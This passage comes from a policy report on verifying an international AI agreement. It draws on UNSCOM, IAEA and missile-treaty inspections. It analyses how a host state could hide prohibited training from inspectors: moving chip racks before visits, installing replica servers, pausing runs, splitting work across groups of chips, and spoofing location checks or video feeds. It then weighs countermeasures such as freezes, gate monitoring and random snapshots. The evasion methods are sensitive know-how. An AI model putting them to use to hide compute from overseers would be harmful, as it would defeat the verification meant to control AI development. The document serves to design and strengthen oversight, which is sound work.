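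Document searches were meant to expose false declarations. Iraq could hide or destroy its own papers while it delayed inspectors at the gate, but it could do nothing about papers held by its foreign suppliers. Tucker describes how the suppliers' records helped to reveal the biological program. They showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media for bacteria in 1988, of which UNSCOM could account for only 22. Iraq said the rest had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. A visit to the clinics might not have disproved this, but the suppliers' records did. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year for diagnosis, from packages of a kilogram or less, while the missing media had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

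### Inspecting the people who hid things

In 1996 UNSCOM began inspecting the organizations it suspected of moving hidden equipment. The first of these missions, UNSCOM 143, visited 14 sites between 8 and 17 March. According to the April edition of the same United Nations report, Iraq delayed the inspectors at five of the sites, for more than 17 hours at one, 12 hours at another, four hours at a third and about three hours at each of the other two.

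The longest delay, 17 hours, was at the Ministry of Irrigation in Baghdad, where the inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out. When they entered, they found an incinerator burning and could no longer find out what had been in the building. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, said that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, pointed out in a letter to the United Nations (1996) that the team had not found the missiles, components or boxes of documents it had alleged were there.

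Interviews were more productive. Iraq had claimed that a girlfriend of Kamel's told it about the documents on his farm. In August 1996 it admitted inventing her to keep UNSCOM from investigating the security services. UNSCOM also learned from interviews about the missile parts at Major al-Majid's villa.

The investigation was much less reliable about what Iraq still had. In August 1998 Scott Ritter, who had led many of these inspections, resigned from UNSCOM. A Washington Institute forum report from that time includes the claims that Iraq was hiding the components of three nuclear weapons, complete except for the fissile material, and that it still had between five and twelve long-range missiles. The Iraq Survey Group later found no such weapons.

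According to the same forum report, Iraq changed its concealment arrangements every 30 days, so inspectors who were delayed would arrive too late. This claim was plausible given how Iraq had behaved in 1991, but it also meant that an empty site could never count as evidence against concealment. Inspectors who investigate a concealment organization need to decide beforehand what result would make them drop a lead.

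### Sensitive sites, palaces and the spying affair

Iraq weakened the no-notice right further by negotiating over particular kinds of site. In June 1996 it turned UNSCOM away from four of the six sites on one mission's list. The Security Council demanded immediate access. Ekéus then agreed on special procedures in Baghdad for "sensitive" sites, which belonged to the Republican Guard and the security and intelligence services. Inspectors had to wait for a senior Iraqi official to arrive before a small group, at first four people, could enter. Ekéus told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the procedures guaranteed that inspections would happen, although they "implied some delay of access".

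UNSCOM suspected these same organizations of hiding things. Iraq did not keep to the new bargain at first. In July it twice stopped the next team on the road to a site, saying that the route passed through "presidential areas". A short delay might have been tolerable if everything on the site had stayed where it was, but in August vehicles left while the inspectors waited.

In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a separate agreement on eight presidential sites to avert an American attack. Inspectors could enter only with senior diplomats present as observers. The first visits took place from 26 March to 2 April. Duelfer, who led the inspectors, stressed in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998) that the visits were not a search and that Iraq had had over a month to prepare. At the sites outside Baghdad,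 the team found largely empty buildings with no documents or computers.

The visits came with more than a month's notice, so inspectors had almost no chance of finding anything portable. The visits gave UNSCOM aerial photographs, building plans and exact site boundaries, which would have helped inspectors notice changes on later visits if UNSCOM had not left Iraq for good that December.

In September 1996 Iraq alleged that the United States was using UNSCOM to collect military intelligence, and Ekéus called the allegation baseless. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In March the Post added that American technicians, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed its camera pictures.

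From 1996, UNSCOM intercepted the radio traffic of units it suspected of moving hidden items, relying on friendly governments for equipment and decoding. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so information about concealment could also be used to find him. When American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included buildings of the Special Republican Guard and the security services.

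The disclosures showed that one of Iraq's stated reasons for keeping inspectors away was partly true, though they did not show that its earlier obstruction had been innocent, since Iraq had started hiding things in 1991. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Most of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. Under an AI agreement, a host will want to know who built a monitoring device and where its data goes, and it can cite UNSCOM as a precedent.

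### What the IAEA changed

Before 1991, the IAEA's standard agreement required a week's notice for most routine inspections and 24 hours' notice for sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent. The IAEA could also make some routine visits unannounced. Limited access was a larger problem, because routine inspections normally covered agreed points where declared material was present. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon drove governments to strengthen it.

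The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a model agreement that a state can accept in addition to the standard agreement. It gives inspectors access to any place on a declared nuclear site, including buildings where the state has reported no nuclear material. Article 4 requires at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at the site for a routine inspection or design check, they can ask for access to another building there with at least two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They must give their reasons in writing and enter during regular working hours.

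At Tuwaitha in the 1980s, this would have let an inspector at the reactor ask to see Building 80 the same morning. Two hours is enough time to switch off a machine and lock away some papers, but not to remove a calutron.

#### Environmental sampling

Environmental sampling works even when the host has had time to remove equipment. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual dust particles, some about a thousandth of a millimeter across. Enrichment changes isotope proportions, so a single particle can contradict a declaration. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, although it had declared only one. The IAEA adopted the method for regular use in 1996.

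#### Mailbox declarations and random visits

A fuel factory presents a different problem, because material passes through it all the time. If the operator can finish its records after hearing that inspectors are coming, it can make them match whatever is in the building. With a mailbox declaration, the operator commits to its records first:

1. Each day it enters the contents of new items, such as uranium cylinders, into a computer "mailbox" that it cannot alter afterwards.
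2. It keeps those items available for an agreed period.
3. The IAEA picks inspection days at random and gives little notice.
4. The inspectors measure items and compare them with the entries.

The operator therefore has to decide whether to lie before it knows whether anyone will check. Suppose inspectors visit in each retention period with probability *p* and always catch a false entry when they do. An operator that cheats in *k* periods gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 20 percent, cheating in ten periods gives an 89 percent chance of detection. If the operator knew the schedule of visits, it could cheat between them for years at no risk.

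The IAEA tried the mailbox system for six months in the early 1990s at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina. Staff made daily declarations and inspectors came eight times at short notice, which showed that a large factory could operate this way. The plant was cooperating, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the system would work against an operator determined to cheat.

#### Design information verification

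In design information verification, the operator gives drawings of a plant to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with the building during construction and again later. They look for pipes missing from the drawings and for measurements that don't match, such as a corridor several meters shorter than the outside wall. Laser scanners can record a room in three dimensions, so that a later scan shows what has moved. The method is meant to find concealment such as hidden rooms, disguised equipment and the altered buildings at Al Atheer.

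Inspectors need a plant's drawings early to verify its design. Under the old rule, a state could wait to submit them until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material, by which time the plant might be complete. In 1992 the IAEA began asking for designs as soon as a state decided to build. Iran did not accept the change until February 2003, after an exile group had exposed its half-built enrichment plant at Natanz.

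### Kalaye Electric, 2003

That same February, Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric, but said it had never used nuclear material there. Iran had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA had to negotiate for access. Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but refused to let them take samples until August. By then, the inspectors saw that Iran had renovated the premises considerably since March.

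The swipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium that did not match the material Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002. The admission also explained the loss of 1.9 kilograms of gas, which Iran had blamed on leaking valves.

Iran had about six months between the first requests and the sampling, far longer than any notice period in an agreement, but that was still not enough time to clean the workshop completely. Stripping and repainting the building changed its appearance, but removing every particle is much harder.

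Sampling still has limits. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which raised fears that Iran had produced material close to weapons grade. The IAEA later judged that most of these had probably arrived on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad. The particles had exposed a false declaration, but they could not alone show who had enriched the uranium. Iran went further than renovation at Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, where it demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in June 2004. The inspectors' samples showed no nuclear material, which left open whether any had ever been there.

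### Freezing missile sites and guarding factory gates

Missiles are easier to move than buildings, so a base with too many could send the extras away while inspectors were traveling. To prevent this, the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, let the inspecting side withhold the name of the site until its team had landed in the host country. It had to announce the team's arrival at least 16 hours ahead. Within one hour after the site was named, the host had to stop treaty-limited missiles and launchers from leaving it. The host then had up to nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

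These are pre-inspection movement restrictions, and New START used them too.

| Agreement | Notice of the visit | Deadline for freezing the site |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IAEA agreement, routine inspection | One week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material | None |
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours when inspectors are already at the site | None |
| INF Treaty | 16 hours before arrival in the country | 1 hour after the team names the site |
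| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | 1 hour after the team names the site |

Under the two missile treaties, a host that obeyed the freeze had only an hour to move missiles, even though the inspectors might not arrive until much later. Nothing physically stopped the host from disobeying, but a missile on the road after the deadline was itself a violation, and a satellite might see it. At Fallujah in 1991, the chief inspector asked for a freeze without a rule of this kind to support him, and the trucks drove off. If the rule covers every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item, a freeze also removes much of the argument about what a departing truck was carrying.

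A freeze does not cover items removed before it begins. The INF Treaty addressed this problem with perimeter-portal monitoring, which stationed inspectors permanently at a factory's gates. From 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but the two missiles had similar-looking first stages. The Americans checked every departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They could look inside eight missile canisters a year, and later had an X-ray scanner for rail cars.

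Continuous monitoring at a plant's gate cuts the notice period there to zero, but it is expensive, covers one plant at a time and requires both sides to agree about the equipment. In March 1990 the Soviets moved missiles out of Votkinsk without scanning them, over American objections, because the two sides were still arguing about how to operate the scanner. They settled the dispute within weeks, and monitoring under the INF Treaty continued until 2001.

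Baker finds no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, or in IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol. But he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so the systems have faced few hard tests, and his count cannot include undiscovered violations. The missile treaties also had an advantage that UNSCOM lacked. Each side was both inspector and host, so a government that held up the other side's inspectors could expect its own inspectors to be held up in return.

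### What carries over to AI

The rules on timing, movement and prior commitment could also apply to AI facilities, because they do not depend on anything nuclear. An AI agreement could let inspectors name a data center only after they have entered the country, and require the host to freeze the site within an hour. An operator could file its job records every day, before it knows which days inspectors will ask about, and keep the underlying data long enough for them to check. Inspectors could also compare a building's rooms, cables and power supply with its drawings.

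Inspectors at AI facilities would lack some of the physical advantages that UNSCOM had. UNSCOM could expect a large missile operation to take longer to clear away than a small one, but an operator can stop a training run on 10,000 chips about as quickly as a run on 100. During a one-hour freeze on hardware, an operator could still delete files or send them elsewhere unless the freeze also covered data.

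Environmental sampling does not work at data centers, because it relies on physical residue and computation leaves none. At Kalaye, inspectors arrived six months late and still found evidence on the walls and floors. In a data center, new work overwrites whatever a prohibited run left in a chip's memory. Inspectors who arrived even six hours late would depend on records made during the run, such as power readings or a mailbox declaration, and someone would have had to arrange for those records before the run began.

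Baker recommends developing secure ways to check AI chips and starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal authority to expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and access to declared sites when Iraq exposed the gaps in its system, yet agreeing on the Additional Protocol still took six years.

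## Moving chips before or during a visit

A host has reason to move chips when its violation concerns how many a site holds or where they are. If it is using declared chips at a secret site, it has to bring them back before inspectors look for them. If it has more chips than it declared, it has to remove the surplus. The host in the opening case has neither problem, because its 20,000 chips are all declared and in their racks.

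Baker (2023) includes an appendix on how inspectors could check a country's declared stock of AI chips. It describes four ways to keep unreported chips at a declared data center and suggests how inspectors could find them. The appendix assumes an agreement under which every chip has a unique identifier and a registered location. The agreement allows chips built for data centers only in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or in transit for a limited time.

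| Where the unreported chips are | What inspectors do |
|---|---|
| In a declared server room, among the reported chips | Count the chips in the room and read the identifiers of some of them |
| In a room that supposedly holds no chips | Look inside, use equipment that can detect chips, and leave cameras there |
| In a hidden room | Compare the building with its drawings, and watch for construction with sensors and satellites |
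| On the move during the inspection | Stand at the exits and check what leaves the building or any room they have not yet inspected |

To detect missing declared chips, inspectors would name a random sample of identifiers, and the operator would have to produce those chips. The operator might claim that a requested chip left for another site the day before. Baker proposes making each site keep a chip for a minimum period after receiving it, much like the mailbox rule for uranium cylinders. With a 90-day minimum, the operator couldn't use this excuse for any chip that arrived in the past 90 days. For chips that arrived earlier, the operator would have to name a registered destination, where inspectors could look next. Cameras in server rooms and storage sites would provide a second check.

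Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable because it has several layers and similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. He wrote the appendix to show that such verification is possible and does not propose it as policy. Much of the reliability depends on inspections often happening at short notice and at random times, as he advises.

### How many chips to check

An appendix on costs gives a formula for the size of the sample. For a single inspection it is

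> n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where

- *n* is the number of chips that inspectors check
- *p* is the probability of detection they want
- *M* is the number of chips missing
- *N* is the number of chips declared
- ln is the natural logarithm.

This is the sampling rule from the start of the report, solved for *n*. It assumes inspectors choose each chip independently and might pick the same chip twice, which makes the answer very slightly too high.

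Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a shortage. If 10,000 chips are missing, *M/N* is 0.1 and *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9), or about 22. If 1,000 are missing, *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 230. For small shortages, *n* is close to 2.3 × *N/M*. Baker's full version also multiplies by the number of times a year inspectors need to repeat the check, so monthly visits with 230 checks each would require 2,760 a year.

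These numbers are small for such a large site, but checking a chip by hand can disrupt its neighbors. To estimate the disruption roughly, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, the site would lose 23,000 chip-days to 230 checks, or nearly a quarter of its capacity for one day. Checking a chip's identity electronically would disrupt much less, but inspectors would have to rely on the chip to report its identity correctly.

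A larger sample does not help if the host has enough warning to bring the chips back. If visits instead come without warning on random days, and 1,000 chips are away for 30 days a year, one visit with 230 checks has about a 7 percent chance of catching the shortage. Checking every chip would raise this only to 8 percent, because on most days nothing is missing. Twelve such visits a year would have about a 60 percent chance. Inspectors who can make more checks should therefore spread them over more visits.

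Surplus chips are not on the declared list, so to find them inspectors have to choose rack positions at random and compare the chips there with the list. With 1,000 surplus chips among 100,000 declared ones, they would again need about 230 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If trucks remove the surplus before the inspectors arrive, every chip they check will match the list.

### How long the move takes

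Operators publish little about moving a working AI cluster, so an estimate has to start from the hardware. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell rack, a common type since 2025, holds 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said such a system weighed "nearly two tonnes" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). He was arguing that nobody could smuggle one in a backpack and that there was no evidence of diversion to China, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Someone with a truck and a few weeks could move a two-tonne rack.

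To take out a rack, a crew has to stop the jobs running on it, shut off and drain the coolant, unplug the power and network cables, and roll the rack to a loading dock over floors that can bear the weight. Putting it back takes longer. The crew has to refill the cooling loop, check for leaks, and reconnect every network cable to the right port. Engineers then have to run test jobs, since one faulty link can stall work across thousands of chips.

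Suppose a team of four needs 4 hours to remove a rack and 12 hours to put one back, and the host has five teams working around the clock. Returning chips also takes a day of transport and a day of testing.

| Task | Time needed | 2 hours' notice | 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 2,000 surplus chips (28 racks) | 22 hours | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Remove 10,000 surplus chips (139 racks) | 111 hours | No | No | No | Yes |
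| Return 2,000 missing chips to working order | 115 hours | No | No | No | Yes |
| Return 10,000 missing chips to working order | 382 hours | No | No | No | No |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With ten teams, the host could remove 10,000 chips in 56 hours, which fits into three days, but returning 2,000 would still take about 82 hours. Very large crews can work faster. In 2024, xAI and Nvidia said that training at the Colossus data center in Memphis, a site planned for 100,000 chips, had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived. But builders had already prepared that hall for the racks, and nobody there was trying to hide the work.

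Removing surplus chips is much faster than returning missing ones because the host only has to get them past the gate. The chips can then sit in a warehouse without power until the inspectors leave. They would be harder to find there than in a secret data center, because satellites could not detect them by their heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, concludes that even a working site with the capacity of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could escape detection if its owner hid it well.

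Returning chips can also be faster than the table suggests if inspectors only read labels, because the host could roll the racks into place without connecting or testing them. Inspectors can prevent this by having each sampled chip run a short computation in front of them. The host would then have to restore the power, the cooling and at least some of the network before the visit.

Removing chips may leave traces in the building. Twenty-eight racks use about 3.4 megawatts, so removing them would leave that much power and cooling capacity unused. Inspectors at Tuwaitha noticed a similar mismatch at Building 80. Unused capacity would be weaker evidence at a data center, because data centers often install it before the chips arrive and the host could say it was planning to expand. A 3.4-megawatt drop in metered electricity use on the day after the announcement would be harder to explain.

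Inspectors might learn little from traffic outside the building. Three heavy trucks could carry the 28 racks, which together weigh up to 56 tonnes. A satellite might not pass overhead at the right moment, and a photograph of three trucks at a busy data center would not show what was inside them. UNSCOM had the same trouble with more than 100 vehicles at Al Alam.

### Freezes and gate monitoring

A movement freeze like the ones in the missile treaties would help a great deal against a host that starts moving chips only when inspectors name its site. With one hour before the freeze, none of the five teams could remove a rack. The INF Treaty only had to stop missiles from leaving, but an AI agreement would also have to stop chips from arriving, or the host could fill its empty racks before the inspectors got there. The freeze would also need to cover moves between buildings on the same campus.

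A cautious host would start moving chips as soon as a visit was announced, before the site was named. On the estimate above, a host with 2,000 surplus chips at one data center could remove them in 22 hours, within New START's 32 hours' notice and before any freeze began. The agreement could prevent this by freezing every declared site as soon as one side announces a visit. A freeze of a day or two would inconvenience companies expecting deliveries, but they could keep computing.

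Even without a nationwide freeze, frequent visits would reduce the work the host gets from its surplus chips. Suppose the host removes them whenever a team is on its way, and each time loses one day to removal, three to the visit and five to putting the chips back. With New START's quota of 18 visits a year, the surplus chips would be out of use for 162 days and do a little over half as much work as before. That is a serious loss, but far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. The greater danger to the host may be that someone talks, since it would have to send out crews and trucks 18 times a year.

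Gate monitoring addresses chips that leave before an inspection is announced. Scher and Thiergart propose sending everything that enters or leaves through jointly monitored portals. They think the fences and cameras data centers already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and estimate that such a system could be ready in under two years. The host would then have to get its chips past the monitors whenever it moved them, even long before a visit.

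Gate monitors would see many legitimate shipments, because chips break and operators send them away for repair. Inspectors could read each departing chip's identifier and check that the chip arrives at a registered repair shop or disposal site. Baker sees a possible loophole in disposal, because a host might report melting chips that it had kept. He suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that the host store old chips until they are obsolete.

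Cameras inside the building could record chips being moved without reaching the gate. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as the IAEA does with its own. Video that the operator sends to inspectors would be less reliable. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that a host can stage remote video inspections or use AI to produce a false feed.

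A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further and require continuous on-site verification at declared chip clusters. Its supporting notes cite the precedent of American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. A host would have to accept foreign officials beside its most valuable machines all year, a much greater demand than occasional visits.

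### Replica servers

A host could also leave the real chips where they are and show inspectors fakes. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, in a scheme to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where the Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing its servers, which had already gone to China. Super Micro's own compliance staff were the first to be shown the replicas, including at an audit in August 2025.

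The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors came, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to the replicas. The indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the company appear to have enough data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the group allegedly brought in a team to set up the replicas and arranged its meals and transport.

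One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The prosecutors' account remains an allegation against Liaw, but it is the closest thing so far to a real case of a host preparing AI hardware for inspection.

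Replicas remove most of the time pressure on the host. It can install them on the day the real chips leave, months before any visit, and then has almost nothing to restore before inspectors arrive. A movement freeze would not help because the real chips would already be gone, and an inspector who read only the stickers would appear to find every chip on the list.

The alleged trick depended on the servers being in a warehouse, where nobody expects a machine to be running. In a working data center, an inspector can ask to see the sampled chip run a job, which a replica can't do. Storage sites under an AI agreement would need the same test, with a bench where inspectors could power up any chip they chose.

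### Checking locations between visits

Inspectors could also check chip locations remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers in known places. A server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometers away, so an answer within 3 milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometers. A host can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light in fiber.

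Network equipment also delays the answers, so inspectors have to estimate the distance from typical speeds. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. It warns that a private fiber line can carry signals faster than inspectors expect, which makes a distant chip look closer than it is. GPS is far more precise, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, and the real signals may not reach the inside of a data center.

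Repeated checks would help against a host that returns missing chips before each visit. While the chips work at a secret site, they may take noticeably more or less time to respond than before. If the host keeps them offline, they do not respond. Either way, inspectors have an earlier record that conflicts with the full racks they see during the visit. A change in delay could have an innocent cause, such as a new network route, so IAPS treats it as a reason to investigate.

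The method has three large gaps:

- Surplus chips that the host never registered have no known key, so inspectors do not know to expect an answer from them.
- A move across town may be too short to detect. Twenty kilometers adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip, which ordinary network delays can hide.
- Chips in trucks and warehouses are switched off. Avellar notes that delay-based checks give little visibility during shipping and storage.

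A capable state might also extract a chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer at the declared site. That computer would answer on time while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that existing chips were probably not secure enough against the most capable states and that better ones would take at least two years. They suggested adding a secure processor to existing chips and sealing both in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Development might take one to two years, and production and installation about another year. Installers would need physical access to every chip, so this would work only for chips that inspectors could already find.

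In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to avoid stored keys by identifying chips from small physical differences in the hardware. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. It is much less clear whether the method would work for a million chips, or against a state trying to imitate a fingerprint.

The most recent comparison of these methods comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research center. Its October 2026 report concerns export controls, and one of its authors, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers compared five groups of methods:

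- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- video inspections
- inventory software
- geolocation, which includes GPS and timed signals.

CSET wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and timed signals currently qualify. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up suspicious results, and says timed signals have serious limitations.

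Verifying chip locations would be harder under an AI agreement than under the export controls CSET had in mind. An export official mostly wants to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, so a location accurate to within a few hundred kilometers may be enough, but a treaty inspector may need to know whether the chip is in the declared building or one down the road. The host may also be a state with its own chip engineers and telephone network, whereas export officials usually face smugglers. CSET's ranking supports using timed signals as a cheap way to flag possible chip movements, but it does not show that they could replace visits under a treaty.

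American lawmakers have been considering a weaker combination. The Chip Security Act, as a House committee passed it in March 2026, would require some means of detecting diverted chips and lists "periodic on-site audits" as one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or come at short notice, so a company could move incriminating hardware before an audit. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection follows from the sampling problem. Regulators could address the objection by choosing audit dates at random, without checking more chips.

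### Compared with leaving the hardware in place

Moving chips is most practical for a host with a modest surplus and at least a day's warning. It is much less practical for a host that has to bring back thousands of missing chips and get them working, unless inspectors accept labels as proof. Freezing all declared sites, monitoring the gates and running a live test on sampled chips would together make either move very difficult to complete in time, but inspectors with drawings would still have to deal with chips already in a hidden room.

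Moving chips takes far more people than pausing a job or giving it a false description. Five teams of four on each of three shifts come to 60 workers, not counting drivers and warehouse staff. Any of them could talk to an inspector, and cameras could record the work. A few engineers can stop a training run from a keyboard, and the operator can start earning money from permitted work on the same chips that afternoon.

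A host would therefore have little reason to move chips if the agreement only restricted how they could be used, but it might have to move them if the agreement limited how many each site could hold.

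## Pausing training for a visit and resuming afterwards

The host in the opening case has 72 hours to make 10,000 chips look as though they are doing inference, and it can keep training for most of that time. An engineer can make the switch without touching the racks, by stopping the run shortly before the inspectors arrive, loading a finished model onto the same chips, and resuming the run after the inspectors leave.

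Pausing a training run and resuming it later is easy because large runs are often interrupted anyway. In most of them, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next, so one broken chip halts thousands of others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 chips, or about nine a day at eight chips per server. With 100,000 chips, the study projects a failure every 18 minutes. Companies that train at this scale have had to make sure they lose little time when a run stops and restarts.

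### What a pause costs

Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart. After a failure the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Restarting everything took up to 10 minutes in a test with 98,000 chips.

A planned pause wastes even less work, because the operator can stop just after saving a checkpoint. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart at one stage, and an abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of training on average. When operators ended a run shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes.

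ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has further reduced both the slowdown from saving checkpoints and the time needed to restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent. On 16,384 chips, it could restart a job in 65 seconds after a code change, compared with nearly 13 minutes for sending the whole job back to the queue. Engineers often stop runs on purpose to change the code or data, and one job on 1,000 chips went through 28 separate runs in 10 days. A stop in a training log is therefore not a sign of concealment, although a stop of three days would be unusual.

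The main drawback of a pause for the host is lost training time. If a run needs 100 days and the host pauses it for three, it finishes on day 103, a delay of 3 percent. If inspectors used all 18 of New START's annual visits on this one site and the host paused for three days each time, it would lose 54 days of training a year. A year's work would then take about 17 percent longer, which is still far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

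The host might not have to stop the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues divide a run into 10 to 20 groups of chips, each within one building, and the other groups keep training when one drops out. Google uses a similar method, and according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while a failed group recovers. Both systems were built to cope with broken hardware, but a host could use one to withdraw only the chips in the hall that inspectors are visiting. Inspectors who want to rule this out have to check the whole site at once.

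### The odds of arriving on an active day

Suppose a prohibited run is active on 90 days of the year, and inspectors visit on four random days with no warning. Each visit has a 90 in 365 chance of landing on an active day. The chance that at least one does is

> 1 − (1 − 90/365)⁴ ≈ 68 percent

With twelve visits, the chance rises to about 97 percent. If the host always has more warning than it needs to pause, the chance is zero no matter how many visits there are.

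The host can stop the training run in seconds and, if it has prepared, have a finished model running on the chips within minutes. Two hours' notice, the shortest normally allowed under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, is more than enough. Even a surprise visit may give the host enough time if the inspectors spend half an hour at the security desk. If the host stopped the run without saving, it would lose about half an hour of work, assuming it saved its progress as often as Meta does.

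Arriving on an active day also helps only if the inspectors can tell what is running. If they recognize training half the time, the chance of catching the run in four surprise visits falls from 68 to 41 percent. If they can only look at the racks, it falls to zero. They could read the code on the chips, which Scher and Thiergart point out needs little new technology, but this would expose some of the host's most valuable secrets. Power measurements would expose less, but a host can try to disguise them.

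### Shavit's snapshots

More frequent visits would not solve this, so researchers have looked for evidence of what the chips were doing in the weeks between visits. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed scheme, named after a model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022. It relies on the fact that during training each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, which changes at every step. The scheme works as follows:

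1. At random moments, software built into the chip (its firmware) freezes the chip briefly and copies the weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy, and saves it where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints.
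3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the stored weights and a transcript of the run that produced them.
5. Inspectors choose a few stretches between checkpoints and repeat the training for those stretches only. The result should come very close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences.
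6. If the transcript holds up, it reveals how much computation the run used and on what data, and the inspectors compare this with the rule.

The repeated training would run on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have checked. The inspectors would learn whether the transcript passed, but would not see the model or the data.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times. If the host knew when the next one was due, it could put harmless weights in memory just beforehand, much as it could pause training before an announced visit.

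Let *x* be the share of a site's chips that took part in a run, *t* the length of the run in days, *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *s* the number of chips that inspectors check. Their chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run is

> 1 − [1 − x(1 − e^(−ft))]ˢ

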